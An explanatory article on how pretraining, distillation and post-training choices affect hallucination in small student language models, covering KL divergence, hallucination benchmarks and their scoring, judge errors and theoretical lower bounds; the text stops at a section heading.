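# How pretraining and post-training choices affect hallucination in distilled language models

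## What a distilled model is and what counts as a hallucination

A distilled language model is a small language model (the student) that learned, at least in part, by imitating a larger one (the teacher). Developers distil models because small models cost less to run and fit on a phone or a laptop, and because learning from a good teacher often makes a small model better than training on ordinary text alone. Like every language model, the student sometimes hallucinates, meaning it produces a fluent statement that is false or that the document it was given does not support. How often this happens depends partly on developers' choices throughout training, from pretraining on web text to reinforcement learning.

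### How a student imitates a teacher

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To write, it picks one, appends it and repeats. Ordinary training, called next-token prediction, runs the model over real text and adjusts its weights so that the token that actually came next gets more probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the cross-entropy. If S(w) is the student's probability for token w, and w* is the true next token, then at each position

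cross-entropy = −log S(w*)

This is zero when the student gives the true token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks.

Logit distillation swaps the single true token for the teacher's whole probability distribution, the "soft labels". (Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.) The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far apart the two distributions are, and it comes in two directions. Writing T(w) for the teacher's probability and summing over the vocabulary:

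forward KL = Σ T(w) · log [T(w) / S(w)]

reverse KL = Σ S(w) · log [S(w) / T(w)]

Developers often combine imitation with ordinary next-token prediction. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) uses the loss (1 − α) · cross-entropy + α · KL, where α = 0 is next-token prediction alone and α = 1 is imitation alone.

A toy example shows how the directions differ. Suppose the text so far is "The inventor of the telephone was" and the vocabulary has only three words. The probabilities are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

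| Next word | Teacher T | Student S | Forward term, T · log(T/S) | Reverse term, S · log(S/T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.24 | −0.17 |
| Bell | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.31 | −0.11 |
| Edison | 0.01 | 0.40 | −0.04 | 1.48 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | **0.51** | **1.20** |

Forward KL weights each gap by the teacher's probability, so its largest term comes from "Bell", a good answer to which the student assigns too little probability. Reverse KL weights each gap by the student's probability, so nearly all of its total comes from "Edison", a wrong answer to which the teacher assigns almost no probability. The Edison mistake affects forward KL only indirectly, by taking probability away from the other two words.

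The direction of the KL divergence matters most when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a teacher whose distribution has two peaks and a student that can only form one. Under forward KL, the student's peak spreads over both of the teacher's and puts a good deal of probability in the gap between them, where the teacher puts little. Under reverse KL, the student fits one peak and drops the other. The illustration uses bell curves, so it doesn't show that probability in the gap amounts to hallucination, or how often real students state falsehoods.

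The teacher's entropy, −Σ T(w) · log T(w), is 0.65 here. It measures the teacher's uncertainty and is higher when its probabilities are more spread out. Adding the forward KL of 0.51 gives 1.16, the student's cross-entropy against the soft labels. Training the student cannot change the teacher's entropy, so minimising that cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising forward KL.

Sequence-level distillation is a cruder method in which the teacher writes answers and the student trains on these "hard labels" with ordinary cross-entropy, as if they were human text. It doesn't require the teacher's probabilities or a shared vocabulary, so a developer can use a closed model as the teacher. However, it discards the teacher's uncertainty unless the teacher also put it into words. An answer that begins with "Alexander" gives the student the same target whether the teacher's probability was 0.70 or 0.99.

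Logit distillation on existing text and sequence-level distillation both train the student on text that it did not write. Song and Zheng give the example of a student that makes a wrong step in a mathematical problem, after which the teacher's model solution no longer shows how to continue. They cite an older result from imitation learning, in which a small error rate ε on the expert's own path can, in the worst case, lead to a total error that grows with ε times the square of the number of steps. On-policy distillation addresses this by letting the student write the text while the teacher's probabilities correct it token by token, usually through reverse KL. However, even a capable teacher can give poor guidance when it has to continue from the student's mistake.

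### One small model from start to finish

OLMo 2 1B is a model with about one billion parameters (adjustable weights) from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 publishes the model's data, code and intermediate versions, so researchers often use it for controlled experiments. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, describe how they built it.

Pretraining came first and consisted of next-token prediction on 4 trillion tokens, more than 95% of them from the web. A model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining. A teacher model can contribute at this stage by supplying soft labels for the training text or by writing some of that text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six open models whose pretraining data included roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens.

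Mid-training followed, on 50 billion tokens. This stage keeps the same objective but uses a smaller, more carefully chosen corpus. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. Ai2's mixture was about 47% filtered web pages, 21% mathematics, 17% instruction data and 7% Wikipedia and Wikibooks, with academic papers and question-and-answer threads making up the rest. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already rewritten about 6.5 billion tokens of the mathematics, roughly an eighth of the whole stage, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had written a smaller share. Later, He and colleagues re-ran the stage with soft labels from larger OLMo 2 models, which made OLMo 2 1B a student in the full sense.

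Post-training turns this text-continuing model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example prompts paired with target responses. Ai2 used 866,138 prompts, some from existing collections and some synthetic. When a teacher model wrote the responses, SFT is sequence-level distillation, usually called reasoning distillation if the responses consist of long worked reasoning.

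The next stage is preference optimisation, commonly done with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two responses. For OLMo 2, Ai2 gathered responses from about 20 models and from early versions of OLMo 2. GPT-4o rated them for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. Ai2 used the top-rated response as the preferred one and a random pick from the others as the rejected one. A stronger model can therefore write the responses, rate them, or do both. If it rates them from memory, it can reward a true claim only when it recognises the claim as true.

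The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes its own attempts and an automatic check rewards the correct ones. OLMo 2 1B went through two rounds, one on mathematics and instruction-following and one on mathematics alone. Neither round rewarded a correct name or date, or an honest "I don't know". RLVR needs no teacher, but on-policy distillation can follow it. For the smallest K2-Horizon model, at 0.9 billion parameters, the developers trained specialists with reinforcement learning, merged them, and finished by refining the merged model with on-policy distillation from several teachers in place of SFT.

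In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated OLMo 2 1B's mid-training with 7,814 extra documents, each picked by coin flip from a matched pair, and compared the result with Ai2's own run. Seeing a new document once made its text slightly more probable to the model, and 89% of that average gain remained after SFT, DPO and RLVR. This suggests that post-training mostly leaves in place what the model has already absorbed, although a higher probability for a document's wording doesn't show that the model can answer questions about it.

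By a strict reading, then, even OLMo 2 1B is partly a student of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, though nobody markets it as distilled. The smaller Gemma 2 models are clearer cases, since Walsh and colleagues report that Google distilled them from a more powerful model. He and colleagues name both Google's Gemma team and Meta among the developers that use distillation. Less is documented about many other models. *K2-Horizon* describes data pipelines as the part of development that open releases most rarely disclose, and developers of closed small models often do not say whether they used a larger model as a teacher.

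### Factuality, faithfulness and abstention

Hallucination covers two faults that need separate tests. A factuality failure is a statement that contradicts the facts, and a faithfulness failure is a statement that the supplied text does not support. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) give an example of each in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. In the first, a model asked about Thomas Edison's contributions replies that he developed the first practical telephone. In the second, a user supplies a passage that places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the model's summary places it in the mountain ranges of central Africa.

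The two can come apart. If a supplied document credited Edison with the telephone, a summary that repeated the claim would be faithful and false, and one that silently corrected it would be true and unfaithful. They also call on different abilities. Factuality without a search tool rests on parametric knowledge, meaning the facts a model can state from its trained weights, whereas faithfulness depends on careful use of a text that is already there. A student could lose ground on one and keep it on the other. (Huang and colleagues also count ignored instructions and self-contradictory reasoning as unfaithful, which widens the term considerably.)

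A model can also decline to answer. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of this behaviour, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and treats it as a spectrum, from "I don't know" to a hedged reply. The definition includes refusals made because an answer could cause harm, which have nothing to do with what the model knows and could be miscounted as admissions of ignorance.

Hedging complicates the definition of hallucination. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose reserving the word for confident errors. Under their definition, a wrong answer such as "probably Edison, but I am not sure" is not a hallucination. The proposal is sensible because a reader who sees the hedge knows to check. But it makes the hallucination count depend on tone, which a student model can pick up from its teacher.

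### Three reasons for a false answer

If a model is asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and names a band other than Oasis, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it and failed to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* and distinguish the two cases with a test on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check storage, they show the model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and ask it either to continue the passage or to answer a question. A fact counts as stored if more than half of the gradable answers on either task are right. To check retrieval, they ask four questions without the passage, two in each direction (where did Oasis first play, and who first played at the Boardwalk), and the model must pass all four.

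The test for storage is deliberately lenient and the test for retrieval deliberately strict, so more facts count as "stored but not retrieved" than would under an even-handed test. The distinction itself does not depend on those thresholds. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* and find that wrong answers despite the necessary knowledge are common across models and datasets. The distinction matters in practice because a missing fact calls for a larger model or more data, whereas better post-training might recover a fact that is stored but hard to retrieve.

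Neither reason explains why the model guessed when it could have abstained. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, isolate this choice with questions that have no available answer, for instance because the supplied passage leaves it out. Just before the model writes its first word, they take the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer and subtract that of the most likely token that would begin an admission of ignorance. In ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the difference favoured answering on an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41%. About 98% of the time, the sign of the difference matched what the models went on to write, so it is a fair proxy for their behaviour.

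The same difference also separates answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the problem is control, because the model carries a signal that it should abstain but does not act on it. Yona and colleagues are more pessimistic, conjecturing that models cannot tell their own right answers from their wrong ones well enough. They cite scores of 0.70 to 0.85 on that related task. In their simulation, with a score of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. The two views seem closer than they sound, since a signal of this strength is worth using, but a model that followed it strictly would decline to answer many questions it could have answered.

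A gap in knowledge leads to a hallucination only when the model makes up an answer. A student model that answers 20 of 100 questions correctly and declines the other 80 has less knowledge than one that answers 40 correctly and makes up answers to the other 60, but it states no falsehoods. Many distillation experiments report only the correct answers, so readers can't tell whether the student declined the remaining questions or made up answers to them.

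### Why a small student is a special case

A small student model can store fewer facts than its teacher. In the Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that 85% of the facts they tested were missing from the 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 23% from the 27-billion-parameter model. Writing style takes up far less capacity than facts. Song and Zheng cite earlier evidence that a student can closely copy a teacher's answer style and still lack the teacher's competence.

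This mismatch is why distillation raises concerns about hallucination. A teacher answers confidently about facts it has learned and hedges, if at all, on those it has not. The student has learned far fewer facts. When a fact is missing from the student but not the teacher, training on the teacher's text shows the student a fluent, specific answer where the reply from a model of its size should be "I don't know". Soft labels do not remove the problem, because they reflect the teacher's uncertainty rather than the student's. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text but still corrects it towards the teacher's probabilities.

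Ai2 ran into a minor version of this with OLMo 2. Some of the synthetic training examples mentioned a knowledge cutoff date, and Walsh and colleagues noticed that such examples were associated with models inventing cutoff dates of their own. The models had picked up the wording without any fact to support it. The team filtered these examples out for the 1B and 32B versions.

But distillation could also help a small model learn facts as well as style, because a teacher's probabilities contain more information per token than the text alone. He et al. found that moderate forward-KL distillation during pretraining tended to raise factual recall, the share of open-ended factual questions that the student answers correctly. During mid-training, the same method lowered factual recall relative to ordinary next-token prediction.

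## How hallucination is measured

Factual recall measures only how many answers are correct. Researchers have built several kinds of tests that also measure hallucination, but each kind defines it differently, and the choice of definition can reverse the ranking of two models.

### Short factual questions

The simplest tests check whether a model can recall a single fact by comparing its reply with a reference answer. TriviaQA (2017) was an early standard, but Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, consider it too easy for current models. They built a harder set, SimpleQA, with 4,326 questions such as which US television station first aired the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*.

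Human trainers wrote the questions and kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. Wei and colleagues then dropped any question that a second trainer, working independently, answered differently. A third trainer answered a random 1,000 of the remaining questions. The team estimated from the mismatches that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty, mostly because a question is ambiguous or reputable sources contradict each other.

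SimpleQA may put some distilled models at a disadvantage because it over-represents questions that GPT-4 gets wrong, and a student trained on GPT-4's text could have learned the same mistakes. The questions were also hard for Anthropic's Claude models, so the difficulty is general, but it may differ between students of different teachers.

A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A hedged wrong answer still counts as incorrect, which makes SimpleQA stricter than the definition that Yona and colleagues propose. The headline figure is an F-score, the harmonic mean of two percentages: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of those attempted. For n questions with c correct and i incorrect answers, it simplifies to

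F = 2c / (n + c + i)

Each guess adds 1 to the denominator of the F-score and, if it is right, 2 to the numerator. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. For a small student model with an F-score of 10%, a 5% chance is enough to break even. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing and suggest instead averaging scores of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −k for a wrong answer. With k = 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempted answers are right, and none of the eight models they tested came close to that.

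Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned up the SimpleQA benchmark to produce *SimpleQA Verified*, which has 1,000 questions. The original included 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. They removed near-duplicates, reconciled conflicting sources and evened out the topics and answer types. This made the test easier, but when they had to choose between questions, they favoured ones that three leading models had all answered wrongly. Average scores barely changed because the two effects roughly cancelled out.

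Both versions draw on obscure facts that a model may never have seen. FACTS Parametric, a test within *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), uses only questions of wide public interest whose answers appear in Wikipedia, so a wrong answer is less likely to mean that the fact was missing from the training data.

SimpleQA can also measure calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage and found them consistently overconfident. They also asked each question 100 times and compared how often a model gave its most common answer with how often that answer was right. Accuracy rose with frequency in every model, so asking a question repeatedly can reveal uncertainty that isn't visible in a single reply.

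### Scoring that penalises wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) adopts the penalty idea with k = 1. The test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, and originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each model is told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grader marks each response as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a), and these counts give three figures.

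accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (i + p + a), that is, incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

net score = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The 2025 paper calls the net score the Omniscience Index. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores zero when it gives as many right answers as wrong ones.

Two invented models, each answering the same 100 questions, show how far these figures can diverge. Neither gives any partial answers.

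| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 15 |
| Incorrect | 70 | 25 |
| Not attempted | 10 | 60 |
| Accuracy | **20%** | 15% |
| Hallucination rate | 70/80 = 88% | 25/85 = **29%** |
| Net score | −50 | **−10** |
| SimpleQA F-score | 21.1% | 21.4% |

Model A answers more questions correctly, but Model B gives far fewer false answers. The F-score barely reflects this difference. Which model is better depends on how much harm a false answer does. If a correct answer earns one point and a false answer loses k points, A scores higher only when k is below one-ninth, meaning that nine false answers do less harm than one correct answer does good. This is true for few uses of a factual assistant.

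Models with similar F-scores can have very different hallucination rates. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had an F-score of 8.6% and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku had 8.2%, but GPT-4o-mini declined 0.9% of the questions and Haiku declined 75.3%. By the AA-Omniscience formula, their hallucination rates would be 99% for GPT-4o-mini and 21% for Haiku.

A model that declined every question would do well on both penalised measures. Its hallucination rate would be zero, and its net score of zero would have placed it fourth of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. In practice, even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could halve the penalty.

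The hallucination rate also depends on how much a model knows. If Model B learned the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it would have 35 right, 25 wrong and 40 not attempted. Its rate would rise from 29% to 38%, even though it still gave 25 wrong answers. Partial answers lower the rate because they enlarge the denominator without counting as hallucinations. Comparing a student with a baseline therefore requires the underlying counts as well as the rate.

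Jackson and colleagues take their reference answers from authoritative publications. They contrast this approach with *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark they describe as testing for contradictions with the input or the training data. The distinction matters for distillation because a student that repeats a false claim from its teacher's text is wrong about the world but consistent with its training data.

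In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, corrected ambiguous or faulty ones, and added new ones. The formulas stayed the same, but scores from the two versions are not comparable, and most models score lower on the new one because the easy questions are gone. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a different leader for each measure: Gemini 4 Carbon for net score (54), Claude Fable 5.1 for accuracy (68%) and Gemini 4 Argon for the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

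### Long answers split into claims

Wei and colleagues note that it is an open question whether a model that is accurate in one-line answers stays accurate over a whole page. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests long text directly by splitting it into atomic claims and calculating the share that the evidence supports. "Edison, born in Ohio in 1847, invented the telephone" contains three claims, two of them true, so it would score 67%. Later tools include LongFact, a set of open-ended prompts, and VeriScore, which scores only verifiable claims.

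A refusal contains no claims, so its score would be zero divided by zero, and the experimenter has to choose a value. Suppose two models each receive 100 requests for biographies, and 60% of the claims are supported in the biographies that either one writes. The first model declines 10 requests and the second declines 60. If the experimenter leaves refusals out, both score 60%. If refusals count as fully supported, a model with refusal share r and support s scores

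(1 − r) · s + r

which gives 64% for the first model and 84% for the second. Fine-tuning could thus appear to add 20 points of factuality to a student that had only learned to refuse more often. If refusals count as zero, the order reverses, with 54% for the first model and 24% for the second. Length causes a milder version of the same problem, because a model can raise its score by writing less and keeping to safe claims.

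In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) check long answers for details chosen in advance. They pick a random entry from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and ask a model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular details, such as the actor Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. Each correct detail earns one point, as does a refusal, but a reply that barely resembles the subject's Wikipedia description earns none. Refusing therefore scores higher than answering when a model would get less than one detail right on average.

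This design gives credit for abstention, but it treats a missing detail the same as a false one, so a student that left out the children would lose as much as one that invented some. The design also checks only the three requested details, so it can miss other invented details in the 200 words.

### Questions about things that do not exist

If the subject of a question is made up, any substantive answer is an invention. Jung and Gonen (2026) created over 60,000 such subjects for *PhantomBench* by recombining pieces of real names. For example, they spliced "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". For events and other named entities, they attached a common pattern to a fragment of another name, which produced a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They discarded any result that appeared in Dolma, a collection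 of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text. A few of the remaining names could still be real, particularly if someone coined them after Dolma's 2023 cutoff.

For questions about things that do not exist, the hallucination rate is the share of all replies that do not abstain. Saying that the thing does not exist counts as abstaining. Every other reply is wrong, so this rate matches the AA-Omniscience formula with no correct or partial answers. It does not depend on how many facts a model has stored, so the test is useful for checking whether a student invents more than its baseline.

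The wording of the question has a large effect. Six widely used models of 7 to 12 billion parameters hallucinated on average 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed and 33.4% when asked what it meant. The gap can be much wider. GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, had rates of 2.4% and 41.0% on invented terms at a medium reasoning setting. Models are evidently more likely to make up an answer when the question presupposes that its subject exists, so PhantomBench figures are comparable only if they come from the same mix of questions.

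A model that refused everything would get a perfect score here too, so Jung and Gonen also asked the same kinds of questions about common real concepts. Most models abstained more on the invented concepts. But three of those with the lowest hallucination rates (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to decline more of the questions about real ones, so part of their apparent reliability may be general caution.

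The test's value depends on whether behaviour on made-up names is related to real gaps in knowledge. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the abstention rate on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with the rate on rare real concepts, compared with 0.322 for common ones. This is good evidence of a link, although over 40% of the variation remains unexplained.

### Checking an answer against its source

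Tests of faithfulness compare the output with the supplied document instead of a reference answer. They often use an entailment model, which classifies whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. In Huang and colleagues' Nile example, the summary that misplaces the river's source contradicts the document. If a summary added that the Nile flows into the Mediterranean, the document would neither support nor contradict the addition, even though it is true. Counting such additions as hallucinations can change the measured rate a great deal.

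The direction of the check also determines which errors it detects. Robertson and colleagues use an entailment model to test whether the reply contains a known fact, which detects omissions. To detect additions, a faithfulness check tests whether the document supports each claim in the reply.

When a model finds its own sources, a test needs to check both whether each source exists and whether it supports the claim. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a benchmark that researchers in Switzerland and Germany built from three-turn conversations. It measures the two kinds of error separately. On research questions, giving Claude Opus 4.5 web search cut the rate of nonexistent sources from 38.6% to 7% and the rate of unsupported claims from 83.9% to 29.5%. A test that checked only whether sources existed would have missed most of the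 remaining errors.

Faithfulness checks can also give an unhelpful model a high score. A student model that copies sentences from the document, or declines to summarise it, makes no unsupported claims. A separate measure of whether the reply completed the task guards against this.

### Errors by automatic judges

Most of these tests use a language model to grade the replies, and it does this well when it has a short reference answer to compare against. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded SimpleQA replies, 100 from each grade category, and disagreed with only two of the grades. But the error rate can be much higher in a rare category than it is overall. When the third human trainer answered 1,000 questions, the grader marked 56 answers as incorrect, but 15 of those were correct.

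Haas and colleagues looked for replies that were hard to grade by having the grader mark each reply ten times with increased randomness, then reading the replies whose marks varied most. Approximate numbers caused some of the inconsistency. After the team added an acceptable range to each numeric reference answer, the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions. Other difficult replies hedged or claimed that the information did not exist. These matter more for measuring hallucination because the grader has to choose between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which directly affects the hallucination rate. Under the revised instructions, the grader marks a reply as "not attempted" if it lists several candidate answers without settling on one.

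The original AA-Omniscience instructions are inconsistent about numbers. They treat "100.2 million" as correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the reference answer is 28 million.

Long answers are harder to grade. In Robertson and colleagues' validation, the check on whether a reply matched its subject agreed with human judgement 79.19% of the time, and the check on individual facts 87.74%. Suppose a judge randomly mislabelled 12% of hallucinated answers and 12% of the rest. True hallucination rates of 20% and 30% would then appear as 27% and 35%, shrinking the gap from ten points to under eight. Random errors mostly obscure differences between models in this way, but systematic errors can make models appear to differ when they don't.

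A judge model may be biased towards models from its own family. This is a particular worry with distillation, because a student imitates its teacher's style and the judge may be that same teacher or a closely related model. In a separate benchmark of office work, Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three judges to reduce this bias. AA-Omniscience relies on a single grader, although a reference answer leaves less room for such bias. The company has also replaced that grader twice, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash Preview and then, in August 2026, to GPT-5.6 Luna, so scores from different months can differ for reasons unrelated to the models being tested. Jackson and colleagues raise a similar concern about the questions, since GPT-5 wrote them and their phrasing may suit GPT-5 models.

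A judge can also be accurate but miss hallucinations because its task is too narrow. Jung and Gonen's judge checks only whether a reply abstains, and on 120 sample replies it agreed with the human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another. But when the researchers read 64 abstentions, they found that 11 contained false information about a related subject, and the hallucination rate treats all 11 as safe.

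### Prompt format and floor effects

The format of the prompt complicates any comparison of a model before and after post-training. A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues text instead of answering questions, so experimenters usually show it a few solved examples first. A chat model normally receives the question alone. If every example ends in a confident answer, the base model will tend to give another confident answer, whatever it knows, and part of the difference in hallucination then comes from the prompt. To isolate the effect of post-training, an experiment would have to run both models with both formats. Jung and Gonen avoided this problem by testing only instruction-tuned models, but their results therefore cannot show what instruction tuning changed.

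Small models are also subject to a floor effect. When a test is so hard that a model gets almost nothing right, its score has little room to fall. Four of the eight models in Wei and colleagues' first results scored below 10% on SimpleQA, with Claude 3 Haiku lowest at 5.1%. The team had partly anticipated this. Late in the writing, they replaced one of the four GPT-4 models used to select questions with the weaker GPT-3.5, so that the benchmark would provide some information about smaller models.

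For a model with 5% accuracy, the margin of error on the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified is about ±1.4 percentage points. A student that fell from 5% to 4% would have lost a fifth of the tested facts it knew, but the drop could be mistaken for noise. The original SimpleQA has 4,326 questions and a margin of about ±0.6 points, so it is better for detecting small losses despite its flaws.

The floor on SimpleQA affects accuracy much more than it affects the split between wrong answers and abstentions. In Haas and colleagues' results, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite tie at 10.2% accuracy, but Nano attempted 42% of the questions and Flash Lite 84%. Their hallucination rates work out to 36% and 82%, a gap far too large to be noise. SimpleQA is therefore a good test of whether a small student invents more than its baseline, though it poorly measures whether the student knows less. An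 older, easier set such as TriviaQA can be more informative about knowledge, because questions that are too easy for a leading model may still be hard enough to test a student with a billion parameters.

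## What theory predicts

Most mathematical work on hallucination concerns models that learn from ordinary text. Applying its theorems to a distilled model takes an extra step of reasoning, which can fail even where the theorems hold.

### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, only from text that states them, because they don't follow from a rule as sums do. Kalai and Vempala (2024) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated model must make up arbitrary facts at a certain minimum rate, whatever its architecture.

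The proof assumes that each training document is an independent draw from a fixed source, states at most one arbitrary fact, and contains no errors. It also assumes that false statements of the relevant kind far outnumber true ones, and that the training data contains no evidence about which unseen statements are true.

Here, a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text at the same rate, on average. For example, statements that the model generates with a probability of one in a million each would appear, on average, once in every million statements of real text.

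Now remove one example from the training data at random. Its fact is new to the remaining data only if it appeared exactly once, so the share of once-seen facts estimates how often the next fact from the same source will be new. (Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.) A calibrated model has to give unseen statements at least roughly that much probability in total, because real text does. But the model cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods:

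hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − small corrections

The hallucination rate here is the share of a model's statements about arbitrary facts that are false. Suppose a fifth of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears only once. Then about a fifth of a calibrated model's birthday statements will be about people whose birthdays are not in the data. Roughly one in 365 of those will be right, so just under 20% of the model's birthday statements will be false.

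The corrections can be large. At 99% confidence, one of them is 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so this correction is 0.82, and the 2024 formula guarantees nothing about birthdays. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a tighter version that also allows for prompts and "I don't know" answers. The equivalent correction is 2/364, about half a percentage point, and another correction shrinks as the training data grows. With a once-seen share of 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million training examples and 18% for 100 million. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can have an error rate of no more than about 20% in this case, so the guaranteed minimum is close to the lowest rate a calibrated model can achieve.

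The bound doesn't apply to facts that appear repeatedly, such as Einstein's birthday, or to systematic facts like arithmetic. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to get these wrong, though a model may still lack the capacity to store them. They also see no statistical reason for unfaithful summaries, since a system could check each summary against the document. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no false statements, which the bound allows because such a model is badly miscalibrated.

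Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination, however. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) defines innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under the same assumptions, a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and a model that never innovates cannot hallucinate. More data doesn't help if the model keeps innovating at the same rate. To avoid inventing birthdays, a student therefore has to give only dates it has learned and otherwise abstain.

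Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how hallucination varies with the share of facts that appear only once in training. They used simple models that predict each item from the one before, trained on 10,000 statements about films. Hallucination rose from about 0% to 50% as the once-seen share rose from 0% to 100%. Miscalibration also rose, and because the theoretical lower bound on hallucination subtracts miscalibration, it allows hallucination to rise more slowly than the once-seen share. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples made models overconfident about those facts and cut hallucination by up to 40%. A teacher that keeps writing about the same well-known facts might have a similar effect on its student, although they did not test distillation.

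### From judging statements to generating them

The once-seen bound depends on the data and on calibration but not on the number of parameters, so it cannot explain why a small model would hallucinate more than a large one trained on the same text. Kalai and colleagues derive a more general result that can explain this difference.

They compare generating text with judging whether a given statement is valid. The test for judging is half valid text, drawn in proportion to how often it occurs, and half errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test: if there are E possible errors, it accepts a statement when it gives it a probability above 1/E and rejects it otherwise. With V valid statements,

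generation error rate ≥ 2 × judging error rate − V/E − δ

where δ is the difference between the probability that the model gives to the accepted statements as a group and their probability in real text. It is a weak measure of miscalibration, and ordinary pretraining tends to make it small.

The proof considers the two mistakes a judge can make:

- If it accepts some share of the errors, each of those has a probability above 1/E, so the model generates them at least that often.
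- If it rejects some share of valid text, the model must place about the same share of its own probability on rejected statements, give or take δ. Valid statements can account for at most V/E of this, because each has a probability of 1/E or less, and the rest goes to errors.

Adding the two shares gives the bound. The factor of 2 appears because each mistake affects only half of the test.

A model can judge badly because the data contains no pattern, as with birthdays, or because the model itself is too limited. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the second cause with the trigram model, an older type that predicts each word from only the previous two. It has to continue "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model cannot tell them apart and must be wrong at least half of the time,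 however much data it trains on.

A small student is a much less extreme case. If it cannot store every fact its teacher stores, then even at its best it will judge statements less accurately than the teacher could, and its error floor will be higher. This step is an inference, since Kalai and colleagues mention distillation only as an example of training on valid dialogues and do not compare teachers with students.

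Neither bound explains errors about facts that a model has learned. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that describes a physicist in terms that fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, then adds that this physicist did not formulate special relativity. A model may still answer "Einstein" because it has so often seen the name beside the theory. On 2,925 such questions about pairs of scientists, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight model configurations. Many of the errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. The questions force a choice between two names, so they don't test abstention.

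### When a guess pays

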